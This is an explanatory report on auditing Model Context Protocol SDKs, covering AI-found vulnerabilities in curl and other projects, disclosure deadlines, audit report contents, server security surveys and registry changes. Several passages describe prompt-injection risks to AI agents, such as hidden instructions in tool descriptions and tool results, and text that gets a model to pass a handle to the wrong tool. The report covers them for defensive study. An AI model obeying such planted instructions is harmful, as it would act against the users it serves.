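In both Patch the Planet and OSTIF's work after the DARPA competition, people reproduced the flaws before maintainers saw them. Anthropic makes similar commitments in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Under its policy, a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding, Anthropic labels the report as AI-generated and includes a patch where possible, and it tries to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports. However, 63% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November went out without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked to receive them without it.

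Stenberg advises people who report flaws to begin with a short explanation written by a person, and to include a working test, a patch and the affected versions. He thinks someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences doesn't yet understand it well enough to report it. He finds AI-written reports far too long, often hundreds of lines that repeat the same point.

A patch sent with a bug report often saves maintainers little time. A few of OSS Scanner's patches were almost right, but more often the curl team had to work out the fix themselves. A maintainer who understands the code must review even a correct patch, and 11 of the 41 real bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. Still, requiring a patch shifts some of the work to the sender, who has far more computing power than a volunteer project.

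### How audit firms use models

In March 2026, Trail of Bits described its own use of AI. According to a summary in *How to operationalise AI-native security auditing without losing trust*, the firm standardized on Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote a policy for using it and created a scale to measure how well its staff use it. The firm also reported that auditors working with AI find about 200 bugs a week. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of auditors or the share of bugs that clients accepted. The firm's ExecuTorch audit, finished a month earlier, produced fewer than five findings per engineer-week.

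The security testing industry has begun to set rules on AI. CREST, a membership body for testing firms, has launched an AI charter with about 60 founding signatories, more than a tenth of its members. Packetlabs, a security firm, interprets the charter to mean that qualified testers stay accountable throughout an engagement.

Woeste (2026) announced an OSTIF policy, due in July 2026, on how its security teams use AI in open-source audits. The policy was also meant to serve as a collection of good practices for other firms. A search in December 2026 found no published copy.

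Readers of an audit report have good reason to want it to state which code people reviewed and which code a model reviewed. If the auditors write only that they reviewed the login code, readers can't tell whether a person read it or a model checked it and produced no findings. Trail of Bits' 2022 report on curl lists the parts that its consultants reviewed manually, and a report today could give separate lists for people and models.

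### When a model finds nothing

On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had found none. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that, within days, AISLE found six flaws that received CVEs. AISLE sells a competing scanner, but curl assigns its own CVEs, so AISLE couldn't have issued them itself. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw after using Anthropic's scanner. In rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Some of the faulty code may have been added after the August scans, but probably not all of it.

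A clean result from a model is therefore weak evidence on its own, as it is from a human auditor. For it to count as an audit, the people who ran the model would need to publish a record of what it did:

- the exact version of the code, how they built it, and which parts did not build;
- the model, its instructions, and the trust model it worked from;
- which files the agents read, and which functions their tests actually ran;
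- how many times they repeated the scan, because a second run may find different flaws;
- every candidate they rejected, with the reason.

Much of this is easier to record for a model than for a person, since software can log each file an agent opens. But a log shows only that the model received the text. A model can open the session code without considering what happens when two clients use the same request number.

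Planting flaws in code, as DARPA's competition did, would directly test how well a model detects them. An independent engineer could add ten flaws to a private copy of an MCP SDK, such as a missing ownership check or a server that accepts login tokens issued for a different service. The flaws would have to be new, because the model may have read the advisories for old ones. If the model found nine, its true detection rate for flaws of that kind could still be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, though most human audits provide even less information about their detection rate.

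Anthropic's ledger covers findings, not scans, so it doesn't provide this kind of record. The company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May and had reported flaws in 680 by November. It names a project only after a finding's disclosure period ends. Outsiders therefore can't tell if it has scanned the MCP SDKs and found nothing, or has found flaws that are still private.

### Can Claude review MCP independently?

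Anthropic created MCP, some of its employees still help maintain the protocol, and the code for the October fixes to the TypeScript SDK came from an account for Claude. An audit of that SDK by Claude would therefore be useful but not independent.

If a model reports a flaw and supplies a working test, anyone can run the test to confirm it, regardless of who wrote it. But if the model finds nothing, readers have to trust the people who chose the scope, wrote the instructions and decided what to publish. If they told the model to accept MCP's policy on stdio, for example, it would have no reason to report the behavior that OX Security criticized. A model may also repeat its own wrong assumptions when it reviews code it wrote. This risk is plausible, but these programs have not measured it.

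An outside firm could avoid most of these problems by choosing the scope itself, running models from at least two companies, and publishing all the results without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's models would be an obvious second choice. OpenAI also has a stake in the protocol because ChatGPT relies on MCP, but it has less reason to defend Anthropic's design decisions. The curl results suggest using several tools would be worthwhile even if nobody doubted Anthropic's motives, since AISLE's scanner found flaws that the two larger companies' tools had just missed.

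## Reporting flaws privately and publishing the results

A person or model that finds a flaw in an MCP SDK has to tell the maintainers without telling attackers. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. This is harder for MCP than for most projects because several of the ten SDKs may share one flaw.

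### One report, step by step

Before version 1.4.0, HTTP servers built with the Rust SDK accepted requests addressed to any hostname, which exposed them to DNS rebinding. In this attack, a malicious site's domain name points first to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's machine. The browser still puts that domain in the Host header, so a server can refuse the request by checking the header. OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8, because an attacker could use any tool on the server.

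Under the Model Context Protocol security policy, a report of such a flaw goes through six steps:

1. The researcher files a private report in the Rust SDK's repository on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Every official SDK accepts private reports, and so does the specification. The project asks researchers not to use public issues.
2. The Rust maintainers confirm the flaw and check that the policy covers it. Stolen sessions and leaked tokens are in scope, for example, but most crashes over stdio are not.
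3. They check whether other official SDKs have the same flaw, and work out with those SDKs' maintainers how serious it is in each.
4. If the specification caused the flaw, they take the problem to its maintainers.
5. The maintainers of each affected SDK prepare a fix, and GitHub assigns a CVE.
6. All the affected SDKs release their fixes and advisories together.

The specification already had a rule for servers to guard against DNS rebinding, so it didn't cause the Rust flaw. A faulty rule in the specification would take longer to correct than a flaw like this one, because the last two versions came out eight months apart. SDK maintainers could add their own check in the meantime.

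The Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group helps direct reports that don't belong to any one repository. According to the project's site, anyone can join the group, so it isn't a safe place to discuss the details of an unfixed flaw.

The maintainers' advisory may remain the only detailed account of the flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is supposed to add its own analysis to each CVE, but it had a backlog of more than 27,000 entries at the end of 2025, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*, the entry for the same flaw in the TypeScript SDK, shows GitHub's score of 7.6 and none from NVD.

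### Five advisories in five months

At least five of the ten SDKs lacked protection against DNS rebinding or left it off by default. They did not publish together.

| SDK | Advisory published | Days after the first | Fixed version |
| --- | --- | ---: | --- |
| TypeScript | 2 December 2025 | 0 | 1.24.0 |
| Python | 2 December 2025 | 0 | 1.23.0 |
| Go | 2 April 2026 | 121 | 1.4.0 |
| Java | 7 April 2026 | 126 | 1.0.0 |
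| Rust | 6 May 2026 | 155 | 1.4.0 |

The Python and Go dates come from GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), and the Java date from a vulnerability listing titled *modelcontextprotocol*.

The two December advisories described the attack and the missing protection, so an attacker who read them could have searched the other eight SDKs for the same gap. It would have been easy to find in the Java SDK, which according to Mondoo did not check the Origin header at all, although the specification required this. Patches reveal as much as advisories do, because anyone can see which lines a fix changed in an open-source project and then look for code elsewhere that does the same job without those lines.

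The advisory dates may overstate how long users were exposed, since the Go and Java fixes could have come out before their advisories, as the Rust fix did. The Rust fix was released on 9 April, 128 days after the first two advisories and 27 days before Rust's own advisory. During those 27 days, attackers could read the change, but automated tools couldn't alert developers without an advisory. The MCP policy is undated, so it may not have existed in December 2025, and the advisories don't show whether anyone checked the other SDKs then.

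Releasing everything together is difficult because the slowest team sets the date. If each team has a 90% chance of finishing its fix within 30 days, independently of the others, five teams would all finish in time 59% of the time, and ten teams only 35%. MCP's support tiers make this worse. Tier 3 teams have no deadline, so a Tier 1 team that waits for one will probably miss its own deadline.

One compromise is to agree on a date and have any team without a fix ready publish a workaround. The Rust advisory includes one for people who can't upgrade, which is to put the server behind a proxy that rejects unexpected hostnames. The same advice would have protected Go, Java and Rust users in December. Not every flaw has a workaround this simple, and some users won't see the advice, but those who do are better off than if they had heard nothing for four months.

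### The 90-day deadline

If a researcher promised to stay silent until a fix was ready, a maintainer could leave the flaw in place for years. Deadlines prevent this. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for undiscovered flaws in widely used software, sets the best-known one. It gives each vendor 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor does so, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users can install it first. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. A flaw fixed on day 89, for example, becomes public on day 119.

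A strict deadline can do harm when a fix is nearly ready. According to Tech Brew, Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 over a flaw that Google published under its 90-day rule, two days before Microsoft's fix was due. Vendors can now ask Google's Project Zero for a grace period.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of much earlier public notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor and product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but reveals nothing about the flaw itself. For instance, an early entry in its *Reporting Transparency* (2025) shows only that the team reported a flaw in Dolby's Unified Decoder on 27 June and that the 90-day deadline would expire on 25 September.

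Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wants to shorten what the team calls the upstream patch gap, the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in products that include the supplier's code. MCP SDKs have the same gap. With early notice, a company that builds a framework on the TypeScript SDK could have someone ready to test and release an update.

Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers." The commenter woodruffw disagreed in *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a Hacker News discussion. A small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could concern security. Once people know a fix is coming, they can watch for it and start writing an attack as soon as it appears. A fix is harder to spot among a busy SDK's other changes, but a model can read them all with little compute.

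### Anthropic's move to 30 days

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, shortens the company's deadlines for flaws that its models find in other people's software. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the old and new deadlines.

| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
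| High and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| No reply, so Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a patch before full details | 45 days | 30 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. For a serious flaw, this would bring the limit to 44 days, less than half of the old limit. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so rating a flaw as medium rather than serious gives the maintainer 15 more days.

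Two exceptions in Anthropic's policy matter for MCP. When many projects share a flaw, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and help they need before it publishes. It also expects some changes to technical specifications to take longer than 30 or 45 days, and will negotiate a date in those cases. A flaw in several SDKs or in the MCP specification would probably qualify for extra time, but the policy doesn't specify how much.

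As far as its published policy shows, Google has not made the same change for flaws found by its own AI. Its AI flaw-finding project, Big Sleep, adopted Project Zero's 90-day disclosure period and early notices in 2025. Anthropic also gives early notice, through a public ledger. After Anthropic reports a flaw, the ledger shows its severity but hides the project's name until the disclosure period ends, whereas Project Zero names the project and hides the severity. The ledger is therefore less useful to attackers choosing a target, but developers can't use it to tell whether to expect an update.

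### Is a shorter deadline safer?

Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadline for serious bugs to 30 days mainly because other people may independently find the same flaws. A 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that this was unlikely, so a flaw could stay private for a long time. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, also attributes the change to the chance that several people with similar models may now find the same flaw.

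Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. If somebody else has a 2% chance of finding a flaw each month, the chance that they find it within 90 days is about 6%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the chance is 20% within 30 days and 49% within 90. Nobody has published the real rate for SDK flaws, but there are examples of two parties finding the same flaw. Belt and the security firm Cycode separately reported essentially the same login weakness in the Python SDK, and AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic reported it.

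However, publishing an unpatched flaw at the deadline ensures that attackers know about it. If a fix takes 60 days whatever the deadline is, a 30-day limit leaves users exposed to a public flaw for a month, while a 90-day limit keeps the flaw private until it is fixed, unless someone rediscovers it. The shorter deadline makes users safer only if it speeds up the fix or if users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw.

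AI also makes it easier to work backward from a patch to an attack. The best models can already reproduce most of the known flaws in the CyberGym test, and reproducing a flaw is much, though not all, of the work of building a reliable attack. This is a good reason to publish full details sooner after a patch, because secrecy protects less once attackers can work out the details themselves, and defenders need the details to check their systems. It is a weaker reason to give developers less time to write the patch, since attackers have no patch to study until it is released.

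The argument for longer deadlines is that many maintainers can't keep up. By 2 November, Anthropic had sent an average of more than seven reports to each project. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports but patched only about one flaw in eight. The two-week average for fixing serious bugs counts only the flaws that maintainers have fixed. The rest could take far longer or never be fixed, so the average doesn't show that 30 days is enough.

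Some maintainers can handle far more reports than others. When Anthropic found its first flaw in Firefox, three of its researchers checked the report before sending it, and by then Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and has a paid security staff, asked for all of them in bulk without individual checks. A volunteer project might need months to work through that many. Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace with each project probably protects small projects more than any choice between a 30-day and a 90-day deadline.

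A deadline also has little effect unless it is kept. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its dashboard, VulnCheck found 10 flaws that were past the 90-day limit and still secret, and another 168 that would reach it within a month. Anthropic is now giving maintainers an extra 30 days for overdue flaws of high or critical severity, and says it will publish the unfixed ones under the new policy from January 2027. Some maintainers may have stopped taking the old limit seriously, so January will be a better test of the policy than anything so far.

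Thirty days seems reasonable for a flaw in one Tier 1 SDK, since the maintainers already aim to fix serious flaws within seven days. It is probably too short for a flaw in five SDKs at once, unless there is a workaround.

### What an audit report should state

Audits also create a timing problem, because they produce many findings at once and the client usually decides when to publish. The 2022 curl report came out 71 days after the auditors delivered their draft. The ExecuTorch auditors finished their final report at least 117 days after the draft, and the second Kubernetes report came out ten months after testing ended. A researcher working to a 90-day deadline would have published sooner in two of those three cases. Projects can and should release individual fixes before the report.

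No single standard governs what these reports contain, but good ones have a lot in common. A report on an MCP SDK needs to state at least the following.

| Item | What it might look like | What a reader can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact code | The commit, the published package and the MCP version | Check whether they use the code that the auditors saw |
| Scope and exclusions | HTTP and login code, but not the example servers | Avoid treating an unexamined part as safe |
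| Time spent | 160 hours, 90 of them on login code | Judge how thorough the review could have been |
| Methods | Files read by people, files read by a model, fuzz tests run | Repeat the tests, or look where nobody has |
| All findings | Each flaw, with its severity and the conditions for an attack | Decide whether their own program is at risk |
| Fixes checked | The version retested, with its default settings | See whether upgrading is enough |
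| What stays open | Each unfixed flaw and any workaround | Protect themselves, or choose another library |

The figure for time needs to be defined, because published figures for the 2022 curl audit differ depending on what the writer counted. A total also may not show which code the auditors spent their time on, and 160 hours spread over a whole SDK is a very different review from 160 hours on its login code.

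The conditions for an attack are more informative than the severity rating. US government auditors who examined the NVD found that independent evaluators gave consistent severity scores only 12% of the time, according to *Policy Pulse*. Two competent teams could therefore rate the same SDK flaw differently. When auditors and maintainers disagree, the report can print both ratings and the reasons for each. Anthropic's dashboard already keeps separate ratings from its model, the outside security firm and the maintainer.

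Users can learn which modules an audit left unexamined only if the report lists them, and the next auditors can start with those modules. Some maintainers may worry that the list will help attackers decide where to look. It does, slightly, but attackers can already read the source code and guess that auditors skipped an old, dull module.

### Full report, summary, totals or nothing

| What the project publishes | Users | Maintainers | Attackers |
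| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full report | Learn what the auditors covered and what remains unfixed | Get credit for fixes and material for the next audit, but also public criticism | Learn how to attack programs that haven't updated |
| Summary | Learn that an audit took place and roughly how it went | Get publicity, and can leave out bad news | Learn little that the patches don't show |
| Anonymous totals for several projects | Learn which mistakes are common, but not whether their software has them | Can check their own code without embarrassment | Learn which mistakes to look for |
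| Nothing | Get the fixes, if there are any | Can work without pressure | Have only the patches to study |

Publishing the full report is usually best for users, provided the serious flaws are fixed first. The risk is highest for an SDK, because programs built on it may take months to update and attackers can use the report's working examples against them. The auditors can reduce this risk by leaving the attack code out of the first edition and adding it later.

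Anyone who read only OSTIF's announcement of the ExecuTorch audit would have missed the report's most useful advice, which was its warning about untrusted models.

Publishing only anonymous totals makes sense when reviewers haven't agreed on anything with the maintainers in advance, as in the review of 25 AI projects, which did not say which project had which flaws. It would work badly for the MCP SDKs because there are only ten. An attacker could quickly search all of them for each mistake on the list, while a developer using the Go SDK still wouldn't know whether it was affected.

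It makes sense for auditors to publish nothing at first, since maintainers need time to fix the flaws. But if the auditors never publish, outsiders can't tell a thorough audit from no audit, and attackers can still learn about the flaws from the public fixes.

A project can use different forms of disclosure at different stages of an audit. At the start, it could announce the audit firm, the scope and a publication date. This reveals much less than an early notice about a single flaw, because nearly every audit finds something. The project could then publish an advisory with each fix and the full report on the promised date. If a serious flaw were still unfixed by then, the report could give its severity, a workaround and a hash of the withheld details, like the hashes in Anthropic's ledger.

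### Who controls the text

A project that pays for its own audit usually sees the draft report before anyone else outside the audit team. This is useful because maintainers can correct mistakes and need time to write fixes. But it also lets them press for a lower severity rating, ask the auditors to drop a finding, or decide not to publish the report. An auditor who hopes for more work from the client has a reason to agree, and outsiders would rarely find out.

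The ExecuTorch report shows a good way to handle a disagreement. When the developers declined to fix the endless loop in XNNPACK, the auditors kept the finding and marked it unresolved, so readers can see both the flaw and the developers' position.

The people whose software is being examined may be the ones who ask for confidentiality. According to an Anthropic spokeswoman cited by Tech Brew, organizations in Project Glasswing first asked for agreements that kept findings private. Anthropic later loosened the agreements so that members could share important information more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for findings to be shared outside the program.

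Companies also tend to want more control over reports about their own products than over reports about other people's. In its bug bounty terms, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw in its products exists until they have the company's written confirmation. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it follows its own policy on when to publish.

A contract can even restrict research that is already public. In July 2026 a US judge ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology to take down an article and code about an iPhone flaw. Another company, Magnet Forensics, said the work came from secrets that its former contractor had seen under contract. Paradigm Shift says its research was independent. The judge found that Magnet was likely to win but had not yet decided the case. *Policy Pulse* points out that the usual legal promises to security researchers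 cover claims under anti-hacking laws, but not claims about trade secrets or contracts. The case didn't involve an audit, but an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could face the same kind of claim.

Auditors therefore need a contract that guarantees their right to publish, agreed before the audit starts, when neither side knows how bad the findings will be. The contract could let the client correct factual errors and delay publication until a fixed date, with one extension if a serious flaw is still open. The auditors would keep the final decision on findings and ratings, and the client's reply would appear beside each one. The report would show where anything had been cut. Kubernetes published its call for bids along with its first audit report, and an MCP project could publish these terms with its own report, so that readers would know who made the final decision on the findings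 and ratings.

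## What an SDK audit does not cover

An audit of an MCP SDK does not cover the programs that developers build on it, even if it finds every flaw in the SDK itself. It also covers only one version, and both the SDKs and the servers keep changing.

### Flaws in servers and applications

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 entries in June and July 2025 from six registries, the public directories where people find MCP servers. They scanned code only from the four registries that link to source code kept elsewhere, mostly on GitHub, and reported 833 vulnerable servers. The denominators of their percentages add up to about 31,000, not 67,057, so the rate is about 2.7%. Some servers appear more than once, so both the 833 and the 31,000 may include duplicates.

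Li and Gao ran Semgrep's standard rules on Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code to find dangerous operations inside tools. One charting tool, for example, passed its argument straight to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. The researchers checked 41 flagged servers by hand and found a real flaw in 37, but did not measure how many flaws the rules missed. Both work at the University of Delaware, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and have no evident commercial interest in the result.

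A sound SDK could not have prevented the charting flaw, because an SDK can check that an argument is text but not whether the tool will run that text as code.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers. In four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 live servers, ran an automated testing tool called Corvus on 414 of them, and verified 68 reportable flaws by hand. One flaw was in a document search that put the user's text directly into a database query, so a crafted search could change what the query did. Another was in a tool that fetched any web address it received. When Padilla gave it the internal address where cloud machines collect their credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. This suggests the server tried the address, but a long wait can also mean that nothing answered.

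Whether a better SDK would have helped depends on the type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Servers flagged by Corvus | Could a sound SDK prevent it? |
| --- | ---: | --- |
| No OAuth login | 380 | Partly, by requiring a login unless the developer turns it off |
| Malformed messages accepted | 52 | Mostly, because the SDK parses messages |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions, or tools that change | 47 | No |
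| Commands or database queries built from arguments | 38 | No |
| Arguments that break the tool's schema | 31 | Mostly, by checking them before calling the tool |
| Requests to internal addresses | 29 | No, because some tools have good reason to make them |
| Manipulated file paths and resource addresses | 24 | Partly, by offering a safe function for reading files |
| Instructions planted in tool results | 22 | No |
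| Secrets in replies | 18 | Partly, by hiding internal error details |
| Risky dependencies | 14 | Only among its own |

These flags are automatic, so some are false alarms. One server can also appear in several rows. Padilla does not give the types of all 68 verified flaws, 49 of which were still private when the paper came out. The three that Padilla describes in detail are all in the servers' own code.

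Of the tested servers, 92% did not use OAuth, but that figure overstates how many let anyone in. Some used API keys or fixed tokens instead, and Padilla left out servers that rejected the scanner, many of which probably required a login. In the only round with a count of open servers, 106 of 464 (23%) let strangers call tools without credentials.

The 640 servers are also a small fraction of the more than 21,000 that Censys had found by May, and none of the 640 is a local stdio server. Padilla worked alone and is affiliated with CobaltoSec, which publishes Corvus, so the findings also advertise the tool.

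A third survey supports Padilla's call for safer defaults. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry. The most common serious weakness was exposure to the network without authentication, found in 9.6% of servers, or 6.8% after Kraishan corrected for false alarms. Both figures are far below Padilla's, which is expected because many registry servers run only on the user's own machine. Kraishan blames the templates and frameworks that developers start from, which often accept connections from anywhere by default. An SDK audit that treats unsafe defaults as findings could therefore help reduce the most common serious weakness in the servers.

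The scanner flagged 152 servers for command injection, but only 7 of the 42 flags that Kraishan checked were real, which implies about 25 affected servers. Hidden instructions in tool descriptions are the most discussed attack on MCP, but the scanner found none in the 14,353 servers. Corvus had flagged 47 of 414 servers for that or related problems. Kraishan's patterns catch only obvious instructions, while Corvus also counts tools that change without notice, so the true rate is still unknown. A single person labeled Kraishan's sample, and the paper mentions no product.

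Applications also have their own flaws. Li and Gao connected the code editor Cursor to two servers that each offered a tool called send_email. The model chose the tool from one server, but Cursor called whichever came first in its list, so an email could go through the wrong server. Cursor's developers classified this as a functional issue. An SDK audit would not have found it, because Cursor looked up the wrong tool before passing the call to the SDK.

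### The revision of 28 July 2026

An audit of an MCP SDK finished in June 2026 would have described code that its maintainers were about to change a great deal. The protocol's July revision dropped the handshake and session identifiers, mainly so that large services could spread requests over many machines. Previously, a remote server needed a shared session store or had to send each client back to the same machine (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

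The revision also removed the server's ability to send requests to the client. Suppose a tool needs the user's approval before it deletes project 12. The server used to ask for approval over a connection that stayed open. Now it replies that it needs input, and the client asks the user and resends the original request with the answer. The server can attach a piece of text called requestState, which the client returns with the answer so that any machine can continue the work.

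The client holds the record of what the server was doing, so a dishonest client could change "delete project 12" to "delete project 13". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the final specification calls for servers to treat the record as if an attacker controlled it, and requires protection against tampering.

Several other duties moved to developers in a similar way.

| Change | What could go wrong | Who can prevent it |
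| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers issue their own handles for carts, workflows and so on | Someone presents another user's handle | The server's developer |
| Clients return requestState | A client alters it | The SDK, if the developer uses its protection |
| Every request carries metadata from the client | A client labels itself an administrator and the server believes it | The server's developer |
| Tool arguments can be copied into HTTP headers | Passwords or keys end up in the logs of machines along the way | The server's developer |
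| Long-running tasks continue after the client leaves | One cheap request starts hours of work | The developer and the operator, with limits |

*The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, describes most of these risks. The three work for Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, and they wrote before the final release. Their claim that security boundaries are now "entirely up to the developers" goes too far. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* page, in the Python SDK documentation, describes a component that seals every outgoing requestState and checks it on return. Server developers can use this component instead of writing their own, and auditors can check it once for everyone who uses it.

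An SDK audit does not cover how a server checks handles, because the SDK can't tell which tool argument is a handle or who owns it. The Model Context Protocol security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing each handle under the logged-in user's ID.

A handle is also more exposed than a session identifier was. Backslash Security, a vendor, points out that the old identifier traveled in a header, while a handle is visible to the model. The protocol's maintainers consider this an advantage, since the model can pass the handle from one tool to another. But an attacker could plant text that gets the model to pass it to the wrong tool. A stolen handle is of little use if the server checks who is calling.

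### How soon the SDKs changed

According to Model Context Protocol, the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the new revision on the day it came out, and the Rust SDK supported it in beta. Tier 2 SDKs have six months to add support, so the Java SDK has until late January 2027. The Ruby SDK had full support by the time it reached Tier 1 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A program may not use the new protocol version even if its SDK supports it. Zuplo's *MCP TypeScript SDK 2.0.0* reports that the TypeScript release kept the November 2025 protocol as its default, so developers have to turn the new one on. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* reports that the Python release uses the new protocol by default. Microsoft (2026) promised that programs written for version 1 of the C# SDK would keep working with version 2. On release day, Anthropic was still adding support for the new protocol to its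 Claude products.

An SDK that supports the revision does not necessarily follow all of its new rules safely. The revision forbids clients from reusing login credentials with a different login service, but Python SDK versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, which supported the revision, had the login flaw that let a malicious server collect a client's credentials.

### What the earlier audit would still be worth

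An audit of the November 2025 version would still be very useful, because many programs will use that version for some time and the SDKs keep the code for it. Features that the July revision deprecated but did not remove, such as the older network transport, must stay in the specification for at least twelve months, until late July 2027 or later.

Much of the SDK code still parses JSON-RPC messages, starts local servers, follows redirects and checks tokens. Four of the five TypeScript flaws published in October 2026 were in the 1.x line, and three of those four were also in 2.x. An audit of 1.x in June could have found them before most developers moved to 2.x.

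The audit would be least useful for code that didn't exist yet, including the code that protects requestState and checks that headers match the message body. It also couldn't cover the code that chooses between the two protocol versions. The Model Context Protocol migration guide describes a client setting that tries the new version first and falls back to the old one if the server doesn't support it. Auditors should test whether a malicious server can avoid a new protection by claiming to support only the old version.

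So the June report would be a reasonable guide to a program that still uses the old protocol, provided the SDK's code hadn't changed much. For a program that uses the new protocol, the report would be most useful as a list of attacks to repeat.

### Servers that change behind the same name

Users usually choose a server by its registry name, which can stay the same while almost everything else changes. Kraishan's census covered all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, packages or network address. For 41%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

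Most of these silent changes are probably harmless. A large share are rewritten descriptions, where a developer may only have corrected a spelling mistake. The 370 servers whose address moved to a different host are more worrying. Most had probably just changed hosting companies, but as Kraishan points out, neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a move from a takeover.

An SDK audit does not cover server takeovers through a registry. Li and Gao found 212 registry entries that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts and 304 to renamed ones. In both cases, someone else could register the old account name and publish a different server at the address the registry still listed.

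Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's scan. This doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses, since careless projects may have more of both.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) gives a less alarming picture of the same registry. It compared 120 copies of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. About 12% of records changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% of descriptions did. Three-quarters of the servers that Bharti could follow for long enough never changed, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes.

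The two studies are compatible. Kraishan's 51% excludes servers with only one version, which have no earlier version to compare against, and covers up to eleven months. Across all 21,643 servers, the share is 21%.

Neither study observed the tools themselves. The official registry doesn't record tool definitions, and it limits descriptions to 100 characters. A developer could change the text that the model reads, or the code behind a tool, and the server could still count as unchanged in both studies. These figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often server behavior changes.

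Running servers can also disappear before anyone rechecks them. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 did not respond as MCP servers three days later. Some may have been restarting, but others may have moved to a new address with the same flaw.

### Checking servers again

Bharti tested whether reviewers could save effort by rechecking the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking 5% of the registry this way would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, with a regular sweep of the whole registry as a backup. The hash-triggered checks would number about 39 a day. A weekly sweep would add about 2,700 checks a day, and a monthly one about 630.

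Bharti runs a scanner that screens these descriptions and used it as an example. About 4% of its 18,543 published verdicts applied to text that was no longer in the registry. In half of those cases, the scanner had checked a copy that was already out of date.

Kraishan recommends that clients remember each server's host and package hash and report any change. He also recommends that the registry record tool definitions, and that users be asked to consent again when a server moves to a new host. The census found only 441 such moves in the registry's history, so these requests should not bother people much. Asking for consent every time a description is rewritten would produce far more requests, and users would soon approve them without reading.

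Pinning a package's hash blocks malicious updates, but it also blocks security fixes until someone approves the new version. It does not protect against a remote server's operator changing the code behind the same address.

### Keeping an SDK audit current

The most thorough remedy is to audit the SDKs again after each major revision of the protocol. MCP had four revisions in the 20 months after its release, or about 2.4 a year. The earlier estimate, based on the 2022 curl audit, was 55 engineer-weeks a round. At that rate, the audits would take about 132 engineer-weeks a year, or roughly three people working full time.

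Auditors could reduce their work by reading only new and changed code, as Quarkslab did in its second audit of Notary, but they could then miss some flaws that arise from how new code interacts with old code. A good compromise would be to review the changes and repeat every attack from the previous report.

The timing of an audit matters almost as much as the effort put into it. The July release candidate appeared on 21 May, 68 days before the final version, and four SDKs had test releases before the final one. The curl review took less than four weeks, so auditors who were ready could have reviewed those test releases in time. They would have had to check late changes, but they could have found mistakes before anyone relied on the new code. Even so, their results would soon have been out of date, because the TypeScript SDK was at version 2.0.0 by the end of July and 2.3.0 by early October.

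Code review covers the changes made between audits. A second person, or a model whose findings a person checks, reads every change before it is merged. This work never ends. By October, the TypeScript project had more than 2,900 numbered issues and proposed changes. Maintainers could limit the closest reading to changes that affect logins, redirects, message routing or the starting of local programs. If an audit report listed the sensitive files, selecting those changes would be easy to automate.

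A reviewer who reads only the changed lines can miss how they affect the rest of the code. Review can also fail because the reviewer is dishonest, as the XZ Utils maintainer Jia Tan was.

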